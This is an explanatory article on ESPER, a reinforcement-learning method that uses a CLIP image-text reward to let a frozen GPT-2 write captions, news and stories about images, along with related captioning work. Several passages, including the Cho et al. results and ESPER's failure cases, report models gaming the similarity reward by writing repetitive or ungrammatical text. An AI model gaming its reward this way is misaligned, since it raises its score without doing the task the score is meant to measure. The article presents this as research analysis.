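# Jack Hessel and ESPER: reinforcement learning to align language models with vision

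## What problem did ESPER address, and where did the idea come from?

ESPER lets a text-only language model write about images. A small network converts each image into input for the language model. This network is trained with reinforcement learning, mainly using a score for how well the generated text fits the image. Eleven researchers from the Allen Institute for AI, the University of Washington, Seoul National University, Yonsei University and OpenAI developed ESPER. Youngjae Yu and Jiwan Chung are equal first authors, and Jack Hessel, then at the Allen Institute, is the fourth author.

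Yu, Chung and colleagues first described ESPER in a May 2022 preprint, *Multimodal Knowledge Alignment with Reinforcement Learning*. A version with added experiments on commonsense reasoning appeared in 2023 at CVPR, a large computer vision conference, as *Fusing Pre-trained Language Models with Multimodal Prompts through Reinforcement Learning*. The acronym stood for "ExtraSensory Perception with Reinforcement learning" in the preprint and "Extending Sensory PErception with Reinforcement learning" in the conference version.

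### Language models, CLIP and two kinds of alignment

A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token, draws one, and repeats. Most of the ESPER experiments use the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A model is frozen when those numbers stay fixed while something attached to it learns. In reinforcement learning, the policy is the model being trained, which chooses actions (here, tokens), and the reward is the number that training is meant to increase.

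The score in ESPER comes from CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained on 400 million images and accompanying texts from the internet. CLIP has two halves. One turns an image into a vector, the other turns a text into a vector, and the fit between them is the cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two:

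cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Vectors that point the same way score 1, and vectors at right angles score 0. Each training step takes a batch of N true image-text pairs and compares every image with every text. It raises the similarity of the true pairs and lowers that of the N² − N false ones.

Radford and colleagues first tried to train a model that writes captions, but abandoned this because it was inefficient. The model learned to recognise the object classes of ImageNet, a standard benchmark, three times more slowly than a simpler one that predicted only which words occur in the text. Matching whole texts to images, instead of predicting words, made learning a further four times faster. As a result, CLIP can score how well a description matches an image but cannot write one. ESPER is one of several attempts to combine CLIP with GPT-2, which can write text but has no access to the image.

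In the title of the ESPER preprint, "alignment" means modality alignment, or making a model's text fit an image or a sound. In AI safety the word usually means preference alignment, or making a model's behaviour fit what people want. Yu and colleagues did, however, adapt their reinforcement learning code from a preference alignment project, which trained a summariser on human feedback.

### Why captions were the bottleneck

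The usual way to connect a language model to images is to train on images paired with texts written for them. The best-known collection, COCO, has over 110,000 training images with five captions each, which Radford and colleagues call small by modern standards. Laina, Rupprecht and Navab (2019), in *Towards Unsupervised Image Captioning with Shared Multimodal Embeddings*, point out that crowd-sourced captions need extensive quality control and cleaning, and that annotators paid by the image tend to write short, repetitive ones. Yu and colleagues add that every kind of text one might want about an image would need a new collection, and that for some kinds, such as statements of ethical norms, matching images hardly exist.

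Yu and colleagues' other complaint is that captions are too literal. A COCO caption names the main things in view and what they are doing, while GPT-2 learned from far more varied text. They argue that a model trained on images with literal captions may write in a plainer style and reason less flexibly than the language model it started from, though part of this is conjecture.

The usual metric, CIDEr (Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh, 2014), also favours literal captions. It represents each caption as a vector of its runs of one to four words, giving less weight to runs that are common across the dataset. The score is the caption's average cosine similarity to several human captions for the same image. (The common version, CIDEr-D, includes a factor of ten, and papers usually multiply the result by a hundred, so a score of 110 is ordinary and is not a percentage.) Vedantam and colleagues designed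 CIDEr to measure how close a caption is to what most people would write, and they warned that this often differs from the description people like best. A good joke about a photograph will score badly against five plain descriptions of it.

### Earlier ways to connect pictures and language models

One family of methods keeps an existing language model and trains an adapter on image-caption pairs. *Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models*, by Tsimpoukelli, Menick and colleagues (2021), introduced a system called Frozen. An image network turns each picture into two vectors the same size as token vectors, which are placed before the text as if they were its first two words. The language model, with 7 billion parameters, stays fixed. Training compares the model's predictions with the true caption and passes the error signal back through the model to the image network, using about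 three million pairs. ClipCap, by Mokady, Hertz and Bermano (2021), starts from CLIP's image vector, so a light mapping network is enough to translate it into a prefix for GPT-2. One variant also tunes GPT-2, while another keeps it frozen. ESPER reuses the simpler of ClipCap's two mapping networks but trains it differently.

Frozen also offers some evidence on the worry about literal captions. Tsimpoukelli and colleagues trained it only on captions, then asked it questions about images. It answered 29.5% correctly without being shown any examples, against 24.0% when they had also tuned the language model, which is a good argument for freezing. The result is weaker support for the claim that literal captions narrow what a frozen model can do, since the system clearly did something other than caption. But a control version that saw only blacked-out images during training got 26.2%, so most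 of the score came from the language model's general knowledge and little from the picture.

A second family needs no training on images and uses CLIP to steer GPT-2 as it writes. In ZeroCap, by Tewel, Shalev and colleagues (2021), CLIP scores the sentence so far with each of 512 candidate next tokens attached. Five small gradient steps then adjust the language model's stored record of the preceding text so that tokens that fit the image better become more likely, while a second term keeps the probabilities close to their original values. Repeating this for every token is slow, and it means that CLIP has to score incomplete text. Tewel and colleagues found that zebras came out as "striped animals" because GPT-2 builds the word from two pieces, and the first piece, "zeb", scored too low to be kept. Tracking several candidate sentences at once helped.

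*Language Models Can See* (Su, Lan and colleagues, 2022), which appeared in the same month as the ESPER preprint, described MAGIC, a method that drops the gradient steps. MAGIC takes the language model's most likely next tokens (45 on COCO) and ranks them by a weighted sum of their probability, a penalty for repetition and CLIP's score for the extended sentence. Su and colleagues measured it as about 27 times as fast as ZeroCap. However, they first tuned GPT-2 on the target dataset's captions, without the images, so that it would write in the style of those captions.

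The third route is older than CLIP. Laina and colleagues started with unmatched images and sentences. They trained a network to place sentences that mention the same visible things close together in a shared space, and to turn points in that space back into sentences. An object detector then listed what each image contained, and the image was roughly matched with sentences that mentioned the same objects. A second network learned to place the image near those sentences in the space. This method doesn't need captions written for the images, but it does need a detector trained on labelled objects and text about visible things. The generated captions also tended to be generic, and only about 20% of them were unique.

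The phrase "without paired data" needs qualifying in all the CLIP-based work. Tewel and colleagues concede that CLIP itself learned from matching images and texts, the same type of supervision that captioning systems get, but argue that those pairs were collected automatically from the web, while captioning systems learn from curated sets. The same qualification applies to ESPER, so Yu and colleagues claim only that the method needs no *additional* pairs.

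### CLIPScore: from measuring captions to rewarding them

None of these methods uses CLIP's score to train a language model's visual input. The suggestion to train captioners on such a score appears at the end of a paper about measurement. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, asked why automatic evaluation should need human reference captions at all, when a person judging a caption just looks at the picture and reads. Their replacement runs the image and the caption through CLIP and computes

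CLIPScore(c, v) = 2.5 × max(cos(c, v), 0)

where v is the image's vector and c the caption's. The constants do little work. Hessel and colleagues never saw a negative cosine, and the values ran from about zero to about 0.4, so the factor of 2.5 stretches them over a range from 0 to 1.

The main test was how well CLIPScore agreed with human judgments. In Flickr8K-Expert, a set of 17,000 expert judgments, raters graded captions from 1 (unrelated to the image) to 4 (no errors). On a rank correlation where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, CLIPScore reached 51.2 and CIDEr 43.9, even though CIDEr uses human captions for comparison and CLIPScore doesn't. The strongest earlier metric, which also used the image, reached 50.1.

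CLIP might have seen the test images during its training, so Hessel and colleagues gathered 250 personal photographs that had never been online and had two systems caption each one. CLIPScore picked the caption that most human judges preferred in 86% of cases. The judges agreed with one another 93% of the time.

CLIPScore also made mistakes. When the researchers compared true captions with copies that had one thing swapped, such as a bicycle for a motorcycle, CLIPScore ranked the false caption higher about one time in eight. An evaluation that averages over thousands of captions can tolerate such errors, but they are a bigger problem in a reward, because training pushes the model toward whatever scores well, including text that scores well by mistake.

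CLIPScore's larger weaknesses appear when captions aren't literal. One dataset contains captions that people wrote in the voice of a given personality, such as dramatic or sympathetic. People found these captions more engaging than traditional captions of the same images 65% of the time, but CLIPScore ranked the traditional caption higher 80% of the time. Between two personality captions, CLIPScore matched the human choice in 57% of cases, the same rate as always choosing the longer caption.

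CLIPScore did worse on news, where it matched human choices between two captions 65% of the time, against 93% for METEOR, an older metric that compares a caption with a human reference. In one failure, CLIPScore was higher for "The dining room at Elle Decor" as the caption for a picture of a room, while the annotators chose a caption that mentioned the Junior League of New York. The true caption did concern a house tour by that organisation, but nothing in the image showed this. Hessel and colleagues advised against evaluating news captions without references.

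CLIPScore's conclusion lists using the metric as a reinforcement learning reward for *literal* caption generators as promising future work. About a year later, ESPER tried something similar, with the plain cosine similarity, rescaled, as its main reward. It is hard to establish how directly one led to the other. Hessel, Ronan Le Bras and Yejin Choi co-authored both papers, and the CLIPScore acknowledgements thank Youngjae Yu and Ximing Lu, who later worked on ESPER, but the conference version of ESPER does not cite CLIPScore.

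The general idea was not new either. Several captioning papers from 2017 and 2018 had already rewarded a captioner when a retrieval model could find the right image from its caption, usually in combination with a reward for resembling human captions. The conference paper's claim that ESPER is the first method with "multimodal rewards" is therefore too broad. The preprint's narrower claim, that ESPER is the first to use such a reward to align images to pretrained language models, holds up better.

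Cho, Yoon and colleagues (2022) took up the CLIPScore suggestion in *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward*, also from May 2022. They trained a captioner on COCO pairs in the usual way, then continued training with the exact CLIPScore formula as the reward. The captions became more specific, and CLIP could use them to pick out the right image about twice as often as it could with captions from a model trained to raise CIDEr. But they also became repetitive and ungrammatical. One description of an airport ended with "motion position area motionn", and the CIDEr score was 11.2, compared with 124.9 for the CIDEr-trained model. This is reward hacking, which means raising the reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. Vedantam and colleagues had warned about it in 2014, when they added a guard against repeated phrases to their own metric. Cho and colleagues fixed much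 of the problem by adding a second reward for grammar, learned from deliberately scrambled captions.

Yu and colleagues took on a harder version of the task by starting with a language model that had never been trained on images and trying to get it to write news, dialogue and stories as well as captions. CLIPScore had agreed least with people on those other kinds of text, or had not been tested on them. A CLIP reward would pull the output towards plain description, so the style of a news report or story had to come from the language model.

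## How does ESPER train a frozen language model to use images?

ESPER preserves GPT-2's range of styles by keeping its weights frozen. Training changes only the encoder, a small network that turns an image into extra input for GPT-2, so what the system learns about images can affect GPT-2 only through that input.

### From a photograph to a text

The image half of CLIP turns each image into a single vector. CLIP stays frozen, so Yu and colleagues compute these vectors once, before training starts. ESPER's encoder then passes each vector through two layers. The first converts it to the size of a GPT-2 token vector. A tanh function then squeezes each number into the range from −1 to 1, and the second layer expands the result into ten vectors of the same size.

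The encoder has 8 million parameters, while GPT-2 and CLIP together have about 300 million. Yu and colleagues chose a simple network to show that the results didn't depend on a powerful encoder. In the notes published with their code, they describe ESPER as "simply CLIPCap architecture-wise", so the new part is how they train the encoder.

The ten vectors go into GPT-2 together with a text prompt such as "news:". GPT-2 processes them like ten more tokens, though they need not correspond to any word in its vocabulary. If h stands for the ten vectors and y for a text of l tokens, the probability of the text is

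p(y | h) = p(y₁ | h) × p(y₂ | h, y₁) × … × p(yₗ | h, y₁, …, yₗ₋₁)

with the prompt included in the input throughout. ESPER-GPT, the version built on plain GPT-2, needs no particular prompt. GPT-2 has no special token for the start of a text, so training starts each text from one random token, with common tokens more likely to come up.

During training, GPT-2 samples its text at a temperature of 0.7. Temperatures below 1 favour likely tokens. At 0.7, a token that was twice as probable as another becomes about 2.7 times as probable. The samples stay fairly sensible but still vary enough to include better and worse ways of writing about the same picture. An untrained encoder gives GPT-2 no usable information about the picture, so the first texts fit the picture only by luck.

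### Why the CLIP score can't train the encoder directly

Neural networks usually learn by gradient descent, which computes how a tiny change in each parameter would change the score, then adjusts all the parameters slightly to improve it. This requires every calculation from the parameters to the score to be smooth, and in ESPER the step where GPT-2 samples a token is not. A small change to the encoder might raise the probability of "beach" from 0.30 to 0.31, but CLIP receives the sampled text rather than the probabilities, and that text either contains "beach" or doesn't.

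CLIP also scores whole texts, so its score doesn't show which token helped. ZeroCap avoids this problem by using CLIP to score unfinished sentences. ESPER scores only the finished text and treats CLIP as a black box that returns one number.

Reinforcement learning can work with that one number. In its simplest form, the update is

change in φ ∝ A × ∇ log p(y | h)

where φ stands for the encoder's parameters and A for how much better the text scored than expected. If A is positive, the update makes the sampled text more likely, and if A is negative, less likely. The gradient exists because GPT-2's probabilities vary smoothly with the ten vectors. It passes back through GPT-2, whose own parameters stay fixed, and reaches the encoder. No gradient has to pass through CLIP, which, as Yu and colleagues point out, saves time and memory.

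### The reward

For each finished text, CLIP computes the cosine similarity between the text's vector and the image's vector, and Yu and colleagues rescale it:

reward = 50 × cos(image, text) − 10

They chose the two constants so that the reward would have a mean of roughly zero and a variance of about one during training. This implies that a typical text has a cosine of about 0.20 and that a difference of 0.02 is normal. CLIPScore uses the same cosine but multiplies it by a much smaller number.

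| Cosine similarity | ESPER reward | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | −1 | 0.45 |
| 0.20 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.22 | 1 | 0.55 |
| 0.30 | 5 | 0.75 |

For any positive cosine, the two formulas rank texts in the same order. Subtracting 10 has little effect because training compares each reward with an expected reward. The factor of 50 matters more, because a small improvement in fit raises the reward 20 times as much as it would raise CLIPScore. Once the reward includes penalties for bad text, this factor determines how much fluency the system will give up for that improvement.

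### How PPO updates the encoder

ESPER uses a value model, a second network with the same architecture as the policy, to determine whether a reward is better than expected. The value model takes the image and the text and, for each token, estimates the reward still to come. CLIP scores the text only at the end, so these running estimates help identify which part of the text affected the score. The value model learns alongside the encoder and is used only during training.

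The advantage is the reward minus the value model's estimate. Suppose the value model estimates a reward of 2 for the beach photograph. A line GPT-2 generates about a beach tennis tournament has a cosine similarity of 0.28 and therefore a reward of 4, so its advantage is +2. Another line, about parking charges, has a cosine of 0.14 and a reward of −3, so its advantage is −5.

The published formula for ESPER reverses the sign, giving value minus reward. Because the objective is meant to be maximised, the formula as printed would make the parking story more likely and the tennis story less likely. The sample code in *Lecture 4* of the RLHF Book, an online textbook on reinforcement learning from human feedback, follows the usual convention of subtracting the baseline from the reward. The printed sign is almost certainly a mistake, because it would train the system to write text that doesn't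 match the picture.

PPO, the algorithm that ESPER uses, also limits how much one round of training can change the policy. GPT-2 samples a batch of texts with the encoder as it stands, and the updates then use those texts. As the encoder changes, the old samples become a poorer guide to what the system would now write. PPO therefore tracks the ratio ρ, the text's probability under the updated encoder divided by its probability when GPT-2 sampled it. The objective to maximise is

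min(ρ × A, g(ε, A))

where g is (1 + ε) × A if the advantage is zero or positive, and (1 − ε) × A if it is negative. The constant ε sets the limit. Yu and colleagues don't state their value, so take 0.2 purely as an illustration.

For the tennis story, with A = +2, the objective starts at 2 and rises to 2.4 as the text becomes 20% more likely. Without the limit, it would reach 3 at a ratio of 1.5, but the formula keeps it at 2.4, so making the text even more likely in this round gains nothing. For the parking story, with A = −5, the objective improves from −5 to −4 as the text becomes 20% less likely and then stops improving. The limit doesn't apply to changes in the wrong direction, so if an update made the parking story 50% more likely, the objective would fall to −7.5 and the gradient would push the story's probability back down.

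(The formula treats the text as a unit, while the value model produces a number for every token, so the printed version looks like a simplified account of the procedure.)

### Keeping the text readable

Training with a CLIP reward alone can lead to reward hacking. CLIP learned to match texts with images, which didn't require it to distinguish a sentence from a list of relevant words. "Tennis beach racket players tennis" might well score higher than a good news story. Freezing GPT-2 helps somewhat, because the encoder can influence the text only through ten vectors. But those vectors can take values that no real word has, and an unusual input can make a frozen model write nonsense. Yu and colleagues therefore add three terms to the reward.

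The first is a KL penalty. For each token, it compares the log probability under ESPER, which has the image, with the log probability under the original language model, which doesn't. If the image raises the probability of "tennis" from 0.001 to 0.1, the difference is ln(0.1 / 0.001), or about 4.6. The same penalty is standard in preference alignment, where, according to the RLHF Book's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a frozen copy of the initial model is used to prevent "excessive drift". Both models receive the same prompt in that setting, but in ESPER only one has the image, so the penalty discourages some of the changes that training is meant to produce. The weight of the penalty therefore matters a good deal, but the published description doesn't give it.

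The second term penalises any token to which the text-only language model assigns too low a probability. The cut-off is a negative log probability of 70 / l, where l is the length of the text. This is 3.5 for a text of 20 tokens, or a probability of about 3%, and 7 for a text of 10 tokens, or about 0.1%. Yu and colleagues write that they take the "inverse" of the excess over the cut-off, presumably meaning its negative, and multiply it by 0.1. If so, a token with a probability of 0.1% in a 20-token text lowers the reward by about 0.34, as much as a drop of 0.007 in cosine similarity.

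The two terms overlap but penalise different things. If GPT-2 happens to draw a token that is very unlikely both with and without the image, the KL penalty barely changes, but the second term penalises the token. But 3% is a strict standard for an ordinary noun in the middle of a sentence, so the second term must often penalise good words too. Its small multiplier keeps these penalties small.

The third term penalises repetition, because language models tend to give repeated phrases high probabilities, so the other two terms may not prevent them. For runs of each length from one to three tokens, it subtracts the number of distinct runs from the total. If each word is one token, "a dog and a dog" has five single tokens, three of them distinct, and four pairs, three of them distinct, so two single tokens and one pair are repeats. Its runs of three are all distinct. The penalty is a weighted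 sum of these counts multiplied by 0.025.

Yu and colleagues don't list the weights in that sum. If they are all 1, the dog phrase loses 0.075, which a gain of 0.0015 in cosine would cancel. Unless the weights are large, the penalty for repetition is small compared with the reward a relevant word can add.

It is hard to go beyond such estimates because Yu and colleagues report no experiment that removes the terms one at a time. They say that adding the text-only likelihood helped but give no figures. The stopping rule doesn't help detect reward hacking either. Training runs for up to 50 passes over the images and stops when CLIP similarity on a separate set of COCO images no longer improves. Text that exploits flaws in CLIP's scoring on the training images would probably do the same on those.

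### Adding a style, and what "no paired data" means

Plain GPT-2 does not reliably write news after "news:" or a caption after "caption:". Yu and colleagues therefore first tune it on text alone, using ordinary next-token prediction with the matching prompt in front of each example. They then freeze the tuned model and train the encoder as before, which produces ESPER-Domain. One tuned GPT-2 can write in several styles, and the training sources include tweets, blog posts, WikiHow instructions and short stories. For commonsense reasoning, the text consists of statements about the likely causes and effects of everyday events.

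Training with the smallest GPT-2 took about two days on a single A6000, a workstation graphics card. After training, the encoder runs once per image and GPT-2 generates text as usual, without CLIP scoring or a value model.

ESPER's encoder learns from COCO photographs without their captions. It learns that a photograph goes with the word "tennis" from CLIP, which was trained on pairs of images and text. ESPER therefore needs no further pairs when someone wants a new kind of text, but the encoder can learn only the distinctions that CLIP's score reflects. Yu and colleagues say that CLIP doesn't recognize most of the proper names in news articles, so a correct name may score no higher than a wrong one.

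The phrase needs further qualification for some versions. ESPER-CaptionLM uses a GPT-2 tuned on COCO captions, then trains an encoder on COCO images, so the text and images come from the same collection and only the matching between them is missing. This set-up is normal in research on unpaired captioning, which makes the comparison with earlier methods fair, but it is easier than starting with unrelated images and text. The text for the news style also comes from image captions, in this case the news photograph captions in GoodNews. ESPER-GPT skips the text tuning, so it is a cleaner test of what CLIP's reward can do by itself.

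### Using a CLIP reward on a model that already writes captions

*Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward* uses nearly the same reward, but its captioner had already made 15 passes over COCO's images and captions before the 25 passes of reinforcement learning. The method also has no value model. For each image, it scores a caption found by a search that keeps five candidates at each step, then subtracts the score of the caption produced by always choosing the most likely word. It uses this difference in place of the advantage.

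To keep the captions grammatical, Cho and colleagues changed CLIP itself. They made bad examples by randomly repeating, removing, inserting, swapping or shuffling words in human captions. A small network on top of CLIP's text vector then learned to estimate the probability that a caption was grammatical, while the text half of CLIP trained along with it. The final reward was

reward = 2 × CLIPScore + probability of being grammatical

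Adding the grammar term raised CIDEr from 11.2 to 71.0 but made the captions somewhat less precise. CLIP could pick the right image from the caption 35.8% of the time, down from 42.5% without the term but above the 29.5% for human captions. Human judges preferred these captions to a CIDEr-trained model's in 51% of comparisons and preferred the other model's in 31%.

Grammar carries a lot of weight in this formula. Doubling CLIPScore makes it five times the cosine similarity, so going from clearly ungrammatical to clearly grammatical text counts as much as a 0.2 increase in cosine similarity, about half the range that CLIPScore's developers observed. ESPER's likelihood and repetition terms seem to carry less weight, though its KL penalty may make up for that. However, ESPER's terms need no captions. They use GPT-2's own probabilities instead of a separate grammar judge, so they also work for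 a blog post or a story, while a judge trained on scrambled COCO captions has learned only what a good caption looks like.

*Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward* also cites a 2020 system that rewarded captions for containing enough information to answer questions about the image, another precedent for ESPER's multimodal reward. Yu and colleagues distinguish ESPER from Cho's work by its text-only starting point. The difference is substantial because Cho's captioner could already describe pictures and the reward only changed which details it mentioned, while ESPER's encoder had to learn from the reward how to convey anything about a picture.

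## How well did ESPER work, and has the approach lasted?

ESPER captioned photographs better than earlier methods that trained without paired data, as long as GPT-2 had first been tuned on caption text. It could also write news, dialogue and stories about a picture, but less reliably. Other researchers soon got better captions without reinforcement learning, and recent work mostly uses CLIP rewards to improve models that can already describe images.

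### Captioning COCO photographs

Yu and colleagues tested ESPER on the standard COCO test images. ESPER-CaptionLM reached a CIDEr score of 78.2, while the best earlier unpaired method, by Laina and colleagues, scored 63.6. The comparison with the methods that use CLIP to steer GPT-2 shows how much depends on tuning GPT-2 on COCO captions beforehand:

| Method | CIDEr with plain GPT-2 | CIDEr with GPT-2 tuned on captions |
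|---|---|---|
| ZeroCap | 14.6 | 34.5 |
| MAGIC | not reported | 49.3 |
| ESPER | 29.1 | 78.2 |

Tuning on text alone adds 49 points to ESPER's score. Some of that gain has little to do with the image, and in the preprint Yu and colleagues acknowledge that style affects the scores a great deal. But ZeroCap with a tuned GPT-2 still scored less than half as high as ESPER, so the encoder matters too. The comparison doesn't include a tuned GPT-2 with no image, so it's hard to say how many of the 78 points come from matching COCO's style.

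ESPER was also fast. It took 0.65 seconds per image, against 3 for MAGIC and 65 for ZeroCap.

ClipCap, which trains the same encoder on paired data, did better than ESPER, scoring 94.4 with GPT-2 frozen and 108.4 when GPT-2 was trained too. Starting that supervised training from ESPER's encoder instead of a random one raised the scores to 103.1 and 111.1. Yu and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of training complement each other. That seems plausible, though they don't specify whether the frozen GPT-2 was the same in both cases, and a GPT-2 already tuned on captions would have had an advantage.

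ESPER's score fell to 68.2 with a more powerful encoder, ClipCap's other mapping network, which is a transformer (the type of network GPT-2 is built from). Yu and colleagues observed that this encoder needed more training steps and more sampled texts to match the simple one. This extra training is a drawback of learning from a single score per text.

### Commonsense, news, dialogue and sound

The Visual Commonsense Graph tests whether a model can infer what happened before a pictured event, what will happen next and why the people acted as they did. ESPER scored 16.4 without paired data, nearly matching the 16.5 of VisualCOMET, a supervised system. However, every model also received a written description of the event, and a GPT-2 given only this description scored 12.8. Most of ESPER's score therefore came from the text, and the image added 3.6 points.

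A second commonsense test used ATOMIC, a collection of everyday events with their likely causes and effects. ESPER scored 29.7, against 3.3 for the same language model without an image. Because ATOMIC has no images, Yu and colleagues built the reference answers from COCO captions. COMET, a text-only model trained on ATOMIC, extended the captions with inferences, and people filtered the results, leaving 2,000 examples. A high score means that ESPER identified the scene and then wrote what COMET would have written. This is good evidence that the encoder conveys the scene to the language model, but much weaker evidence that the inferences are right.

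ESPER had more trouble with news. On VisualNews, a collection of about a million news photographs, it scored 4.6 on CIDEr, compared with 12.2 for a supervised captioner from 2015. ESPER was slightly ahead on BLEU, another measure of word overlap, but the scores were 0.8 and 0.7 out of 100, so neither system came close to the published captions. Yu and colleagues attribute the low CIDEr score to proper nouns, which count heavily in that metric and which CLIP mostly doesn't recognize. Training the encoder further on paired news data raised ESPER's CIDEr score to 15.7.

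In the dialogue test, models ranked 100 possible replies in a conversation about an image. ESPER ranked the right reply first 14.6% of the time, compared with 5.7% for the same language model without the image. It also beat a partly supervised version of ViLBERT, an image-text model, but this is weak evidence for ESPER because ViLBERT scored only 3.4%, lower than the language model without the image.

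Yu and colleagues also replaced CLIP with Wav2CLIP, a version for sound, and trained ESPER to caption audio clips. It scored 7.9, compared with 6.2 for ZeroCap with the same substitution. They attribute the low scores partly to Wav2CLIP, which gives a noisier reward because it learned from sound categories rather than full descriptions.

### One photograph, five kinds of writing

None of these tests shows whether ESPER can write about the same picture in different ways. A model might produce news prose only because news photographs look distinctive. Yu and colleagues therefore built the ESP dataset (Evaluation for Styled Prompt), which has 4,800 texts, averaging 28 words each, about 1,000 COCO test images. They paid 189 crowd workers to write a blog post, a social media post, an instruction, a story or a news item about each picture.

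ESPER-Domain scored 18.4 on CIDEr, ESPER-GPT 12.8, ClipCap 7.2 and a text-only model 3.9. Adding a prompt such as "news:" lowered ClipCap's score to 5.0, which supports Yu and colleagues' worry that training on literal captions makes a model less flexible. The scores are low partly because each image has about one human text of each kind to compare against, while COCO has five captions per image. Yu and colleagues cut every text to its first 20 tokens to be fair to ClipCap, which had learned to write short captions, so the automatic scores cover little more than the opening of each text.

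Human ratings are more informative here. Three annotators rated each text for 100 of the images on a scale from 1 to 5, with ordinary captions as a sixth kind of writing:

| Writer | Relevance to the image | Informativeness | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZeroCap with tuned GPT-2 | 1.72 | 1.85 | 3.38 |
| ESPER-Domain | 3.48 | 3.08 | 3.91 |
| People | 4.35 | 4.15 | 4.36 |

ESPER closed about two thirds of the gap in relevance between ZeroCap and people, which is probably the best evidence for the method's central claim. Yu and colleagues write that the annotators found ZeroCap slightly more fluent, but their detailed results show this only for instructions and stories. The annotators agreed reasonably well about relevance but much less about fluency, so small differences in fluency mean little.

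### What ESPER got wrong

One test photograph shows a man walking with an umbrella in dry weather. ESPER's blog post, social media post and news item all described him as being in the rain, while its caption said the weather was clear and its dialogue said it wasn't raining. Umbrellas and rain often appear together in the texts CLIP learned from, so mentioning rain probably raises the reward even when the weather is dry. ESPER also miscounted people and invented details that no photograph could supply. A news item about a cat on a chair named the animal Tiger and placed it in New South Wales.

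ESPER had a more telling failure on SWAG, a set of short event descriptions for which a model has to write what happens next. ESPER saw one frame from the middle of each video. When it had to write both the description and the continuation, it scored 19.8, against 0.4 for a text-only model. When it received the description as text, it scored 40.2, slightly below the text-only model's 41.8. Yu and colleagues take the second result as a sign that ESPER preserved the language model's commonsense knowledge. That is a fair reading, but the result also shows that the image did not improve the score when the description was provided.

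ESPER's continuations also tended to repeat the description. In one, a woman does a spin and then "continues spinning around and spinning around". Yu and colleagues attribute this to the reward, which is based on the similarity between the text and the image and can easily be increased by repeating words that already fit the image. This is a mild form of reward hacking, and the penalty for repetition was evidently too weak to prevent it. The audio version also tended to repeat itself, with one caption reading "A toilet is flushed and flushed again." Yu and colleagues suggest developing a better objective for text about images rather than tuning this one further.

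### Captioners that train on text alone

By the time the conference version of ESPER appeared, a simpler method had beaten its COCO score. Nukrai, Mokady and Globerson (2022), in *Text-Only Training for Image Captioning using Noise-Injected CLIP*, described CapDec, which trains without images or reinforcement learning. CLIP turns each caption into a vector, and a language model learns to turn the vector back into the caption. To caption an image, CapDec gives the same language model the image's CLIP vector.

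However, CLIP's image and text vectors sit in somewhat different regions, so a model trained only on text vectors writes inaccurate captions when it receives an image vector. To address this, CapDec adds random noise to the text vectors during training. The model then learns to write the same caption for nearby vectors, which ideally include the vector of the matching image. Nukrai and colleagues set the amount of noise by measuring how far apart the five captions of a single image lie, using only 15 images. CapDec scored 91.8 on COCO.

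Li, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *DeCap*, dealt with the gap differently. DeCap stores the vectors of the training captions and replaces each image vector with a weighted average of them, where

weight of caption i ∝ exp(100 × cos(image, caption i))

A caption with a cosine similarity 0.02 higher than another's gets about 7.4 times the weight, so the average stays close to the best-fitting captions and within the region the language model was trained on. DeCap scored 91.2 this way and 25.7 when it used the image vector directly. Li and colleagues trained this small language model from scratch.

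ESPER compares poorly with DeCap. DeCap still scored 81.5 when its language model was trained on only 1% of the COCO captions, though it kept the full store of caption vectors. Simply retrieving the stored caption closest to the image scored 53.4, higher than MAGIC. Yu and colleagues list a retrieval baseline at only 13.6, so their comparison understates how well retrieval works. Even when Li and colleagues trained DeCap on sentences from novels instead of captions, it scored 31.9, just above ESPER-GPT's 29.1, though they filtered out sentences unlikely to describe anything visible and added a prompt.

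This is probably because these methods learn from the correct next word at every position in a real caption, while ESPER's encoder learns from one score for each text GPT-2 generates. If suitable captions are available as text, it is wasteful to use them only for style and then learn their connection to images by trial and error.

Later methods improved further. *SynC* (2025) lists the scores of several that use a CLIP model the same size as ESPER's, and *Adjudicated Captioning* (2026) reports the highest score below.

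| Method | Year | CIDEr on COCO |
|---|---|---|
| ESPER-CaptionLM | 2022 | 78.2 |
| CapDec | 2022 | 91.8 |
| DeCap | 2023 | 91.2 |
| ViECap | 2023 | 92.9 |
| SynTIC | 2024 | 101.1 |
| IFCap | 2024 | 108.0 |
| *Adjudicated Captioning* | 2026 | 117.6 |

Some of these systems train on text alone only in a loose sense. SynTIC uses an image generator to make pictures for the captions, which creates artificial pairs. *Unleashing Text-to-Image Diffusion Prior for Zero-Shot Image Captioning* (2025) refined this approach and slightly exceeded SynTIC's score with 40% of the training data. *Adjudicated Captioning* leaves IFCap's captioner unchanged but adds other models, trained on paired data, to help choose its output. Its score of 117.6 matches that of SmallCap, a small captioner trained on COCO's real pairs, as measured by Paischer, Hofmarcher and colleagues in *Linear Alignment of Vision-language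 Models for Image Captioning* (2023).

ESPER has long since lost its lead on COCO, but it is less clear whether it has lost its lead on other kinds of writing. CapDec can write romantic and humorous captions, but the main experiments on CapDec and DeCap don't cover blog posts, news items or dialogue. Both methods also assume that text vectors lie near image vectors, which is reasonable for captions but less so for stories or moral rules. ESPER doesn't rely on that assumption, because its language model learns its style separately from the reward.

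### CLIP rewards in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use image-text similarity as a reward in reinforcement learning. ESPER used it to connect a text-only model to images. Recent studies instead start from vision-language models, which already accept images and write fluent descriptions, and use the reward to make those descriptions more accurate or more detailed, as in *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward*.

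The recent reward most similar to ESPER's is in *A Glance Is All You Need* (September 2026). Jain, Barkur and colleagues used the cosine similarity between image and caption as the entire reward, with a newer embedding model in place of CLIP. They measured precision, the share of a caption's statements that a judge model marked as supported, and recall, the share of questions about the image that could be answered from the caption alone. The reward raised precision from 78.8% to 82.3%. Recall barely rose, from 60.0% for the untrained model to 60.2%, though this was the highest of any method they tried.

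Jain and colleagues got higher precision, 84.8%, without a reward. They trained the model's internal representation of each image to match a frozen embedding of that image before the model wrote anything. Because this training didn't depend on sampled words, they could use ordinary gradients. The result weakens the case for a reward like ESPER's when the embedding model is available to train against, but a reward is still useful when that model is accessible only through a company's interface.

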